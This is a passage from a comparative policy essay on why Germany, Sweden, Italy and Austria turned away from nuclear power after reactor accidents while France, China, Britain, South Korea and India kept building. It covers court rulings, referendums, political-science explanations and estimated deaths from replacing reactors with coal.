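After the 2009 election Merkel formed a coalition with the FDP instead. In autumn 2010 the coalition gave reactors built before 1980 enough extra quota to run for about eight more years and newer ones enough for 14, an average of 12. It called nuclear power a "bridging technology" until renewable sources could take over, and kept the ban on new reactors. In return, the utilities had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel, which raised about €6.3 billion between 2011 and 2016 before the Federal Constitutional Court (2017)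 struck it down.

The extension took effect on 14 December 2010. The tsunami hit Fukushima Daiichi less than three months later, on 11 March 2011. On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for the same period while inspectors checked every plant. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service after technical faults and had to stay off.

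Merkel reasoned that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, Germany had to reconsider nuclear power. Her coalition also faced several state elections that month. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists that the elections explained the moratorium, though the industry federation said the minutes were wrong.

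The most important election was in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March. The CDU had governed the state since 1953, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, was one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. The Greens doubled their vote to 24 per cent, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of a German state. Fukushima contributed to the result, but many voters were also angry about a costly railway project in Stuttgart. The election came 13 days after the moratorium, so the result cannot have caused the moratorium, but the coalition learned from it that suspending the extension had not been enough to win back voters.

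Merkel also appointed an ethics commission of 17 people, including scientists, church leaders and business executives. On 30 May it recommended closing all the reactors within ten years. Its influence on the main decision is doubtful, because the government had asked it how to manage an exit, and the coalition agreed on the closing dates the night before the commission published its report.

The Bundestag passed the new law on 30 June by 513 votes out of 600. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The law cancelled the extension, closed the eight reactors that were already off and gave the other nine closing dates between 2015 and the end of 2022.

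### Compensation and the last closures

Three of the four big utilities asked the Federal Constitutional Court to overturn the law. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) and the accompanying judgment explain why they mostly lost. The court decided that the law did not expropriate the owners, because the state took away some uses of the plants without acquiring them. The law did restrict the owners' property, and such a restriction has to be proportionate.

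The court allowed parliament to withdraw the twelve extra years without compensation. The utilities had made concessions for the 2002 quotas but not for the extra years, which they had held too briefly to build their business around. However, the court found that property rights had been violated in two ways. The fixed closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from using a large part of their 2002 quotas at their own plants, and parliament had offered nothing for investments that owners had made in good faith between the extension and the moratorium.

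Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found it inadequate. In 2021 the government settled with the utilities for about €2.4 billion. Most of the money went to RWE and Vattenfall for quotas from the 2002 law, so DW is only partly right to describe the settlement as taxpayers paying for Merkel's "phaseout detour". The government would have owed far less if it had cancelled the extension and restored the 2002 law without adding fixed shutdown dates.

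Russia's invasion of Ukraine reopened the debate in 2022, when Germany lost most of its gas supply a few months before its last three reactors were due to close. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run through the winter, until 15 April 2023. Just before that date, about two-thirds of Germans opposed the closure, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2023). The operators did not want another extension. They had reassigned staff, ended contracts with suppliers and run short of fuel. Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, the country's newest reactors, shut down on 15 April.

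### What would have happened without Fukushima

The 2011 law took away the utilities' extension of 1,804 terawatt-hours and whatever remained of the 2002 quotas at plants that could no longer run. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a large reactor generates about ten a year.) The court put the remaining quotas at 230 terawatt-hours, including 99 for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had closed long before. Owners could still transfer some of the 230 to plants that remained open. Even if they could use none of it, the extension accounts for almost nine-tenths of the loss.

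The seven oldest reactors had little time left under the 2002 law. Together they had 43 terawatt-hours of quota left and could produce about 50 in a normal year. Without an extension, Biblis A would have had to close in 2010, according to the Bundestag Research Services' *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke* (2010). Krümmel, by contrast, had enough quota for eight or nine years. The court found that the nine reactors that stayed open would very probably use up their 2002 quotas before their closing dates, so for them the 2011 law mostly restored the earlier timetable.

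Fukushima's effect therefore depends on whether the extension would have survived without it. The first three rows of the table are estimates based on the quotas.

| Scenario | Seven oldest reactors close | Newest reactors close |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament never passes the extension | 2011 to 2013 | Early 2020s |
| The extension survives | Around 2020 | Mid-2030s |
| A court or new government cancels it in 2013 | Around 2013 | Early 2020s |
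| Actual events | March 2011 | April 2023 |

Opponents had challenged the extension in court before the tsunami. Merkel's coalition had passed it without a vote in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, where it had no majority. On 28 February 2011 five states with the SPD in government asked the Constitutional Court to annul it, and on 4 March 214 SPD and Green members of the Bundestag filed their own case. Nine days before the accident, the Polish research institute OSW explained in *Skarga przeciw nowelizacji ustawy o przedłużeniu eksploatacji elektrowni jądrowych* (2011) that every reactor would have to close by 2021 if the court ruled for the challengers and the Bundesrat then rejected the extension. OSW reported that a ruling might take two or three years.

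The states argued that they were entitled to a vote on the extension because they supervised the reactors and would have to do so for another twelve years. According to the Bundestag Research Services (2010), a junior minister in Merkel's environment ministry had assumed the same in February 2010. Hans-Jürgen Papier, who had just retired as president of the Federal Constitutional Court, also advised the ministry that the states needed a vote. The government replied that the states would only be doing an existing job for longer. Most published legal opinion favoured the states, but the court never decided the question because the 2011 phase-out law made it irrelevant.

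The 2013 election was the next threat to the extension. The SPD and Greens had promised to cancel the extension, and they had led Merkel's coalition in the polls since 2010. By the time of the vote, nuclear power was no longer in dispute. The CDU/CSU won easily, but the FDP lost all its seats and Merkel had to govern with the SPD again. The SPD had protected the 2002 law in its earlier coalition with her, and if the extension had still been in force, it would probably have demanded a return to that law.

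To survive intact, the extension needed both a favourable ruling and a favourable election. If each had a 50 to 60 per cent chance, which is a rough guess, the extension had about a 25 to 36 per cent chance. By 2013 the utilities would have spent money on the older plants, relying on the extension, and the court's reasoning suggests that cancelling it then would have required much more compensation. A coalition with the SPD might have compromised by keeping a few of the extra years to avoid paying it.

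Germany would probably have closed its reactors in the 2020s even without Fukushima. The accident's most certain effect was to shut the oldest ones about two years sooner. It also changed the parties' positions, though that effect is harder to measure. The 2002 phase-out law had lasted only until its opponents won an election. In 2011 those opponents voted for closure themselves, so no likely government in the following decade wanted to reverse the decision.

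### Panic or long preparation

Many foreign commentators saw the decision as panic. The sociologist Frank Furedi, for example, called it policy made "on the hoof" in response to the latest change in public mood (Furedi, in *Knee-jerk reaction as nuclear hysteria engulfs German society*). Good evidence supports this view of the March shutdown. The government acted within four days, before anyone knew what had happened inside the Japanese reactors, and chose which plants to close by age rather than by inspection. Courts later ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given its owner a hearing.

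Germany had also learned nothing new about its own plants. The Constitutional Court noted that nearly everyone agreed on this, including the parties that wrote the law, who spoke only of a "reassessment" of known risks. The utilities argued that it was irrational to accept a risk in autumn for twelve more years and then reject it in spring on the same facts. The court answered that whether to permit a technology with a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is a political decision that depends heavily on public acceptance. Parliament may therefore respond to an accident that changes people's fears, even if it reveals no new danger. The court added that fear alone would often not justify a sudden change that destroyed investments people had a right to rely on.

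The Böll Foundation instead calls the exit the result of a "fifty-year democratic process" in which Germans confirmed their opposition "time and again". This account omits that voters kept pro-nuclear coalitions in office from 1982 to 1998 and elected another in 2009, and that most people opposed the final closures. The foundation also has an interest in presenting the exit as a popular achievement of the movement that produced the Greens.

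Uekoetter, the historian among Kersten and colleagues, argues more convincingly that Fukushima sped up a decline that had been under way for more than thirty years. Utilities had no interest in new reactors, the fast breeder had failed, and even supporters of the 2010 extension defended nuclear power only as a temporary measure. After the accident, Merkel took the "path of least resistance" and stopped risking political support for an industry that was going to end anyway. Her government improvised the date and manner of the March shutdown, but the decision to close every reactor came from the 1986 split between the parties and the 2002 law.

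### Sweden's referendum

Sweden's parties were already fighting over nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident. The Centre Party, which had its roots among farmers, came out against the country's nuclear programme in 1973. Three years later it led the coalition that ended 44 years of Social Democratic government, but its partners supported reactors, and the coalition collapsed over the issue in October 1978.

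Olof Palme, the leader of Sweden's Social Democrats, had long supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum on it. On 4 April 1979, a week after the Three Mile Island accident, he backed one, and the other parties agreed within hours. The researcher Ragnar Löfstedt, in a passage reproduced in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026), attributes the change to Palme's fear of losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in that September's election.

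The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt used the case to test the "advocacy coalition framework", a theory of policy change that treats politics as a contest between groups of allies with shared beliefs. In this theory, an outside shock can change policy by giving one group more power or, occasionally, by changing what people believe. According to Csereklyei's summary, Nohrstedt found that short-term party interests explained Palme's decision better than the framework did. He argued that a shock is more likely to bring major change if the people in power see it as a threat to their basic interests or a chance to advance them. Those interests include votes, office, policy goals and party unity.

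Palme's decision fits this explanation well. A referendum after the election let people vote for the Social Democrats in September and against reactors later, and it spared a divided party from choosing a side during the campaign. But public fear was still a cause, alongside party interests. Palme risked losing voters only because many Swedes were worried about reactors and could vote for the Centre Party instead.

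Sweden held an advisory referendum in March 1980. Voters had three options, called lines, none of which would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. Lines 1 and 2 both promised to phase it out as fast as the need for electricity, jobs and welfare allowed, after finishing and using all twelve planned reactors. Line 2 added public ownership, which let the Social Democrats avoid campaigning for the same text as the Conservatives. Line 3, which the Centre Party supported, would have stopped construction and closed the six operating reactors within ten years.

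| Option | Reactors allowed | Share of vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Twelve, then phase-out | 18.9 |
| Line 2 | Twelve, then phase-out | 39.1 |
| Line 3 | Six, closed within ten years | 38.7 |
| Blank | – | 3.3 |

In total, 58 per cent of voters chose to double the number of reactors before closing them. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* therefore reported the result as good news for the industry, although every option on the ballot ended in a phase-out. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out, but Sweden later abandoned that date. Meanwhile, the government let utilities load fuel into new reactors and finish building the rest. After Chernobyl, the public pressed the government hard to bring the deadline forward, but Nohrstedt found that it never decided to do so.

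Swedish activists founded a Green party only after the referendum, so in 1979 it was the Centre Party that threatened to take voters from a larger party, as the Greens did in Germany. The German Greens became more important over time because the SPD would have lost voters to them in every election if it had supported nuclear power, and eventually needed them as a coalition partner once it opposed it.

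### Italy and Austria

Italians can repeal all or part of a law by referendum if enough people sign a petition, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. After Chernobyl, campaigners collected signatures for three questions on nuclear power, and Italians voted on them in November 1987. The questions covered the government's power to override local councils that refused a plant, payments to councils that accepted one, and the national utility's involvement in reactors abroad, but not whether to close reactors.

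Between 72 and 81 per cent of Italian voters supported repeal. The government went well beyond what they had literally decided and treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole. It stopped construction and had closed the remaining plants by 1990. Csereklyei reports that the vote led to the shutdown of all four Italian plants, but one of them, Garigliano, had not run since 1978. Italy gave up a much smaller nuclear industry than Germany did.

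Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to bring nuclear power back. Opponents had gathered signatures for a referendum against the plan, and the Constitutional Court had approved the question in January 2011, two months before Fukushima. After the accident, the government suspended its plan and tried unsuccessfully to have the vote cancelled. In June, 94 per cent of voters rejected nuclear power, on a turnout of 55 per cent.

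The Fukushima accident may have raised turnout enough to make Italy's nuclear referendum valid, although it did not cause the referendum. No Italian repeal referendum had reached the required turnout since 1995. However, the same ballot included questions on water privatisation and on a law that helped Berlusconi avoid trial. Both brought out his opponents, so the turnout figure does not show how many people voted because of Fukushima.

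Austria rejected nuclear power before any of the three accidents. Its only reactor, at Zwentendorf, was ready to run when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it. Kreisky expected to win and hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against the plant. The opponents won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened. Kreisky stayed in office and won an absolute majority in the election of May 1979.

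## Why France, China and others kept building

Austrian voters stopped a finished reactor from opening in 1978, but French voters never had that choice. In March 1974 the French government announced 13 large reactors without asking parliament to vote on them, and by 1988 France made 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. China, India and South Korea also kept building reactors after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Britain kept trying to build them.

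### France

Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced France's nuclear programme on 6 March 1974, a few months after the oil crisis quadrupled prices. France had little oil or gas of its own. Its state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in standard series from a single manufacturer. The safety inspectors worked for the industry ministry, which also promoted the programme.

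Local people had few ways to stop a plant. In 1975 the mayor of Flamanville, a village on the Normandy coast, let residents vote on whether to accept one, but the government's local representative would not let him call it a referendum. *Plea for Moratorium French Atomic Power Plan Produces Much Opposition* (1975), a newspaper report, described a similar national vote as unimaginable.

French protest was as intense as protest elsewhere, but protesters had no way to reach policymakers through the courts, parties or local councils, according to the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, published in *Resources*. In polls after Three Mile Island, over 75 per cent of French people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the authorities would not tell them the truth about it. Even so, 45 per cent wanted the nuclear programme to continue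 and 37 per cent did not, a slightly better result for the government than before the accident.

The French Socialists had courted the anti-nuclear movement while in opposition. After winning power in 1981, they cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany but continued the rest of the programme almost unchanged. Opponents of nuclear power then had no large party to vote for, and the movement shrank. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded five years later, every major party in France still supported nuclear power.

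French reactors also became more expensive. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, credits the programme's success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, but found that costs rose as EDF built more. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, a later study using figures from France's national audit office, concluded that earlier research had overestimated the rise and that costs fell among reactors of the same size and type. Under either estimate, EDF could absorb increases that would have deterred an American utility, because the state backed it and it did not have to fear that a county or court would keep a finished plant shut.

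France eventually slowed construction because it had enough reactors. It began building only one between 1991 and 2025, Flamanville 3, which took 17 years to reach the grid. In February 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu presented an energy plan that confirmed six more reactors, with another eight under study. According to Institut Avant-garde (2026), a French think tank, the government called the plan "plan Messmer 2".

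### China

Fukushima interrupted the Chinese programme. On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new reactors and ordered safety inspections. The country had 16 reactors in operation and 26 under construction (Bratt 2012, *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*). Work continued on most of the 26. The State Council lifted the suspension on 24 October 2012, after 19 months.

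China remained somewhat cautious after the moratorium ended. The State Council allowed only coastal sites until 2015, and China has still not built a nuclear plant inland, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply drinking water. It also approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018, partly because its first American- and French-designed units were years late. Approvals then rose to an average of about ten a year from 2022 to 2025.

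Germany's three-month moratorium ended in a phase-out, but China had no opposition party that could turn its own pause into one. Even in China's closed political system, though, local protest can sometimes stop a single project. In 2013, officials in the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a nuclear fuel factory after residents marched against it.

Construction costs also followed a different course in China than in the United States. *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (Liu, 2025) summarises a plant-level study that Liu and three colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. Chinese construction costs fell sharply in the 2000s and stayed level in the 2010s, while American overnight costs rose from no more than $2 per watt in the early 1970s to more than $15 at the recently finished Vogtle plant.

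Liu warns against reading too much into the Chinese figures. The savings came mainly from the first few units of a design, and costs have risen again with the newest designs. Costs fell as Chinese factories replaced foreign suppliers of parts, but this is a correlation, and the researchers could not separate the effects of wages, cheap finance, subsidies and large-scale production. The study does show that a country can build dozens of reactors without the cost increases that American utilities faced, which Liu attributes partly to stable regulation. After Fukushima, Chinese builders therefore avoided much of the expense that had discouraged American utilities after Three Mile Island.

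### Britain, South Korea and India

British governments wanted more reactors than they got. In 1974 they planned for nuclear power to supply 43 per cent of the country's electricity, but its share in 1988 was 19 per cent. The anti-nuclear movement was weak, so most of the delays came from problems within the industry.

After Fukushima, the British government asked its chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to review safety. He found "no reason for curtailing" the operation of British plants and recommended small improvements. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, point out that the review was technical and did not cover whether Britain should have nuclear power at all. In a poll that summer, 36 per cent supported new reactors and 28 per cent opposed them. The Liberal Democrats had campaigned against nuclear power in the 2010 election, but as the junior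 partner in a coalition they stood by its agreement to allow new plants.

In Britain, finding companies to build nuclear plants was harder than winning the argument for building them. Construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset began only in 2018, after the government had guaranteed EDF a price for the plant's electricity for 35 years.

South Korea imports almost all its fuel and built reactors steadily through all three accidents. Its politicians divided over nuclear power only after Fukushima and a scandal over forged safety certificates. President Moon Jae-in, elected in 2017, promised a phase-out and stopped construction of two reactors. He then let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish them, and after a month of study and debate, 59.5 per cent voted to do so. Moon's successor cancelled the phase-out in 2022.

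India had 20 reactors in early 2012, which supplied less than 3 per cent of its electricity. After Fukushima, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised a stronger regulator but rejected calls to abandon nuclear power. Bratt reports that thousands of people protested against the nearly finished Koodankulam plant in Tamil Nadu, while businesses that suffered from power cuts welcomed it. The Supreme Court allowed the plant to open in 2013.

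### Open and closed political systems

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered an influential explanation for such differences. He compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, asking how easily outsiders could get their demands into the political system and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

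| | Government carries out decisions easily | Government has difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outsiders | France | West Germany |

Kitschelt's theory predicts that protesters will achieve little in France, where they could neither influence nor obstruct the decision. West Germany's large parties also ignored protesters at first, but protesters could delay construction through the courts and the states. American opponents could speak at hearings and challenge licences. Swedish opponents could work through an established party, and the government could act on whatever the parties agreed. China, which Kitschelt did not study, would fall into the same category as France.

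Other countries fit this pattern less well, because access to decisions helps opponents only if they can persuade the people who make them. Swiss citizens can force a national referendum, which makes their system about as open as any, yet in 1979 they narrowly rejected a proposal to give local people a veto over new plants. India has independent courts and powerful states, but its highest court ruled in favour of the Koodankulam nuclear plant. In South Korea, a citizens' panel chose to resume construction.

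In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested more explanations against the pre-Chernobyl record of 18 rich democracies. He scored each political system on six features, including federalism, referendums and the power of the courts. He found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among politicians, and whether the movement was trying to prevent a first reactor or close existing ones. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht also considers the concept of political opportunity too simple to explain the American, French and West German cases.

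### Whether opinion led policy or followed it

The sociologists Koopmans and Duyvendak argue in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that people turned against nuclear power where the anti-nuclear movement was already winning, and came to accept it where opposition looked hopeless. This reverses the usual assumption that governments gave up reactors because the public opposed them.

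Their evidence comes from eight countries. The table compares the nuclear share of electricity that each country planned in 1974 with its actual share in 1988. The last two columns give the percentage of people who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile, so a positive number means opponents led.

| Country | Planned share (%) | Share in 1988 (%) | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
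|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50 | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| France | 68 | 70 | 2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 37 | −2 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 34 | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 19 | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43 | 5 | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43 | 0 | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23 | 0 | −3 | 49 |

(The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

In 1978 opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in France and Belgium, which later exceeded their plans, and were outnumbered in Italy and Denmark, which ended up with no nuclear power. Across the eight countries, the opponents' lead in 1978 has a correlation of about +0.3 with the proportion of its plan that each country achieved. This is weak, and it would be negative if opinion drove policy. For 1987 the correlation is about −0.8, so by then opposition was strongest where governments had built the least of what they had planned.

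Koopmans and Duyvendak explain this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's situation. People who cannot stop a reactor may feel better if they decide it is safe. But when a government abandons its plans, people may take that as proof the danger was real.

The Italian figures don't fit well with the idea that people adjusted their views to what their country built. Most Italians already opposed nuclear power by the referendum of November 1987, and the government stopped construction and closed its plants only afterward. Chernobyl also happened between the two polls and could have changed opinion directly. In addition, a country can exceed its planned nuclear share of electricity without building every planned reactor if it uses less electricity than expected. The figures are good evidence that early public opinion did not decide which countries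 built, but weaker evidence that opinion adjusted to the outcome.

### Fallout and how people described it

Koopmans and Duyvendak used newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in four countries before and after Chernobyl. Protest surged in West Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no bigger crowds, and the level of protest in the Netherlands did not change. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities kept children off the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground. Across the river in Strasbourg, French officials declared similar lettuces harmless.

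The two sociologists attribute the difference to what was happening in each country at the time. West Germans were already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before Chernobyl. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, so protesters had nothing to oppose. German states and towns issued their own warnings about food and playgrounds, so the federal government could not impose a reassuring account the way the French government did.

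Fallout may have mattered more than they allow. They treat the four countries as about equally affected because local levels varied so much in the first weeks. By their own figures, however, West Germany and Switzerland, which had more protest, also received higher average doses than France and the Netherlands. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) compared fallout, government measures and public opinion, and concluded that reactions were broadly in proportion to exposure, with some significant exceptions. But fallout cannot explain why crowds gathered at Brokdorf in northern Germany, which received little fallout, or why Finland, among the worst-affected countries in Western Europe, kept its reactors and later built another.

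Campaigners across Western Europe used much the same arguments, and the same smiling-sun badge, so better arguments do not explain the difference either. French activists first warned that nuclear power would lead to a police state, but far more people in Germany were persuaded. The historian Kalmbach found that officials in Britain and France gave similar reassurances after Chernobyl, but that the debates in the two countries then developed very differently. Both governments nevertheless supported new reactors from the early 2000s, so these debates had little lasting effect on policy there.

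*The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) makes a similar argument about Fukushima. Hoffman and Durlak analysed official reports from the United States and France and found that both countries treated the accident as a technical failure caused by an extreme natural event. American regulators concluded that the same sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and ordered better instruments, vents and emergency equipment. French regulators required a "hardened safety core", extra protection for the systems a plant needs to survive an extreme event. Neither country's officials asked whether to have fewer reactors. France passed a law in 2015 to reduce the nuclear share of its electricity from 75 to 50 per cent, but presented it as a way to diversify supply.

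German officials also began with technical questions. According to Hoffman and Durlak, three things moved the debate beyond them: a renewable energy industry ready to replace reactors, a sense of kinship with Japan that campaigners used, and the ethics commission's clear moral message. The industry is the most convincing explanation, because the commission reported after the coalition had agreed on closing dates, and Skea and colleagues note that kinship with Japan was not prominent in the German debate. Official language may also result from policy rather than cause it, since a government that has already decided to keep its reactors has good reason to commission a narrow technical review.

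### Fuel and nuclear weapons

French governments said they kept building reactors because France lacked domestic fuel. That explanation fits France, which imported 75 per cent of its energy around 1980, as well as South Korea and Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, and by 2020 reactors supplied more than half of the country's electricity, according to *Anniversary of Chernobyl Finds European Nuclear Power at a Crossroad* (Prokip, 2020).

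But Denmark depended on imports more than any other country in the table and never built a reactor. Italy also relied heavily on imported fuel and closed its plants. China has vast coal reserves, and Britain in 2009 met 80 per cent of its energy needs from domestic sources, compared with 40 per cent in Germany. Energy dependence helps explain why countries start nuclear programmes, as Brutschin and colleagues found, but it is a poor guide to which ones stop. Kolb also tested energy dependence and did not find it decisive.

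In *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK*, Johnstone and Stirling (2015) assessed whether each of nine criteria, some of them outside energy, made Germany or Britain more likely to give up nuclear power. Five concerned the electricity industry, such as the strength of nuclear engineering and the potential for renewable energy. Taken together, these five suggested that Britain was more likely to give it up, because Germany had stronger nuclear manufacturers and got more of its electricity from reactors, while Britain could no longer design and build a large reactor by itself.

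Only two of the nine criteria clearly matched what happened. Britain has nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered submarines, and political scientists rate German democracy more highly on several measures. The military link is plausible because a civil nuclear industry helps maintain the engineers, suppliers and training courses that submarine reactors also need. Johnstone and Stirling acknowledge that they found a correlation, not proof. With only two countries to compare, one or two of the criteria were likely to match by chance.

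Across a wider set of countries, military links explain who kept building reactors better than the quality of democracy does. France, China, Russia and India all have nuclear weapons and stayed committed to reactors, while Germany, Italy, Austria and Switzerland, which turned away from them, have no weapons. But South Korea, Canada and Finland kept building without weapons, and the United States stopped ordering reactors while it had thousands of warheads. Finland kept building even though it rates among the world's best democracies. Military needs may have strengthened support for reactors in Britain and France, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to keep building.

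Divisions between the large parties explain more of these cases than fuel, weapons or fallout do. In France, Britain and India, no party that could win power campaigned to close reactors after Chernobyl or Fukushima and then kept that promise in office. China has no competing parties. South Korea's policy became unstable as soon as its parties disagreed. Party positions are only part of the explanation, because they depend partly on the voting system and on how many voters an anti-nuclear party can take from its rivals.

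### Whether restraint helped rivals

A country that gives up a weapon or a profitable technology may fear that its rivals will get ahead. Giving up nuclear power raised little of this fear because countries use most of their electricity at home. When Germany shut eight reactors in 2011, its nuclear output fell by about 32 terawatt-hours. Skea and colleagues report that lower net exports covered 40 per cent of the gap. That was about 13 terawatt-hours, or roughly 2 per cent of German generation, and Germany still exported more electricity than it imported that year. A phase-out can hurt manufacturers by raising electricity prices, but that gives a rival no reason to build reactors faster.

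Other countries did not visibly speed up construction either. Construction fell in most of the world after Chernobyl, and China suspended approvals in the same week that Germany shut its oldest plants. This is weak evidence against a competitive response, since the accidents affected every country at once and could have hidden a smaller one.

Germany's nuclear phase-out slowed construction in Britain. The German utilities RWE and E.ON, which were dealing with the phase-out at home, withdrew in March 2012 from a joint venture to build British reactors. The Japanese manufacturer Hitachi, which had lost its domestic market, bought the venture that October but gave up the project in 2020. The German engineering company Siemens had left the nuclear business in 2011.

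Exports are the one area where a country could lose business to rivals. In the 1970s a Siemens subsidiary sold reactors to the Netherlands, Iran, Brazil and Argentina. Russia has dominated the market since Fukushima. Construction has begun on more than 20 Russian reactors abroad, in countries including Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh, Belarus, India and China. Over the same period, work began abroad on only five Chinese reactors, all in Pakistan, as well as four South Korean reactors in the United Arab Emirates and two French reactors at Hinkley Point.

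Some common figures exaggerate this shift. Prokip writes that Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, was building plants in twelve countries in 2020, but this apparently includes plants that were contracted but not started. The International Energy Agency found that 94 per cent of recent construction starts were of Chinese or Russian design, but most of those reactors are in China, so the figure doesn't measure exports.

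It is also doubtful that restraint caused most of the loss. German manufacturers had won hardly any foreign orders in the 30 years before Siemens left the nuclear business. South Korea won its contract with the Emirates in December 2009, before Fukushima, and one of the bids it beat came from France, which had not given up nuclear power. The other was American-Japanese. Japan kept promoting exports after its own reactors had shut down, and Hitachi won a tentative contract in Lithuania, but Lithuanian voters rejected the plant in 2012. Russia's success owes much to state finance. The Russian state owns most of the company building Turkey's plant and lent Egypt $25 billion, about 85 per cent of the expected cost of its plant. Few private manufacturers could have matched that finance, even with a busy market at home.

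## What restraint did to safety, health and emissions

Countries that closed reactors or stopped building them got much of their electricity from coal and gas instead. Air pollution from both fuels kills people even when power plants operate normally. A country could therefore reduce its risk of a nuclear disaster but have more deaths overall.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Fossil fuels kill mainly through fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease when people breathe them in. The most widely used death rates for Europe come from a 2007 paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The first four rows of the table give their rounded estimates. The last row adds the highest projection for Chernobyl (40,000 deaths) and all 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have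 generated since the 1950s.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Lignite (brown coal) | 33 |
| Hard coal | 25 |
| Natural gas | 3 |
| Nuclear, normal operation | 0.07 |
| Nuclear, including the accidents | 0.5 |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, hard coal kills about 50 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. The coal figures are uncertain, but not enough to close that gap. *Disease burden and excess mortality from coal-fired power plant emissions in Europe* estimates that Europe's coal plants cause at least 16,800 deaths a year, or 33,900 after a correction for underestimated emissions. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 finding by the US National Research Council that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more early deaths a year.

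Death rates leave out other harm. Scientific American also describes a survey of Ukrainians 20 years after Chernobyl, in which people who had received an extra dose of radiation equal to one year's natural background were less satisfied with their lives. A dose that small has no detectable effect on physical health, so worry is a more likely explanation.

### The German closures

Germany would have needed less coal if the reactors it closed had kept running alongside its new wind and solar plants. Figures in Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2020 draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* show that output from coal plants stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017. Renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours a year.

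Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in the published version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how much more Germany's other power plants generated because of the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on data about German power plants to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They then ran it for two scenarios, one with the closures and one in which the reactors stayed open (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). The difference between the scenarios gave each plant's extra output, and they used the resulting pollution to estimate deaths.

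A reactor costs little to run once built, so it normally runs day and night. When it closes, plants that were idle or running below capacity have to replace its output. In Germany these were mostly coal plants, along with plants in neighbouring countries.

The published paper estimates the social cost of Germany's nuclear closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution. The draft's estimate was $12 billion. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) reports that the draft's total included 1,100 deaths a year, valued at $7.9 million each, and 36 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. If the value of a life and the share of the cost due to deaths stayed the same, the published range would correspond to roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year.

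*Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown* (Renuart and Li, 2024) also found, using a different method, that the shutdown harmed the environment. It compared Germany's emissions with those of a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries chosen to resemble the real one. This method may understate the harm, because some of those countries burned more fuel to export electricity to Germany.

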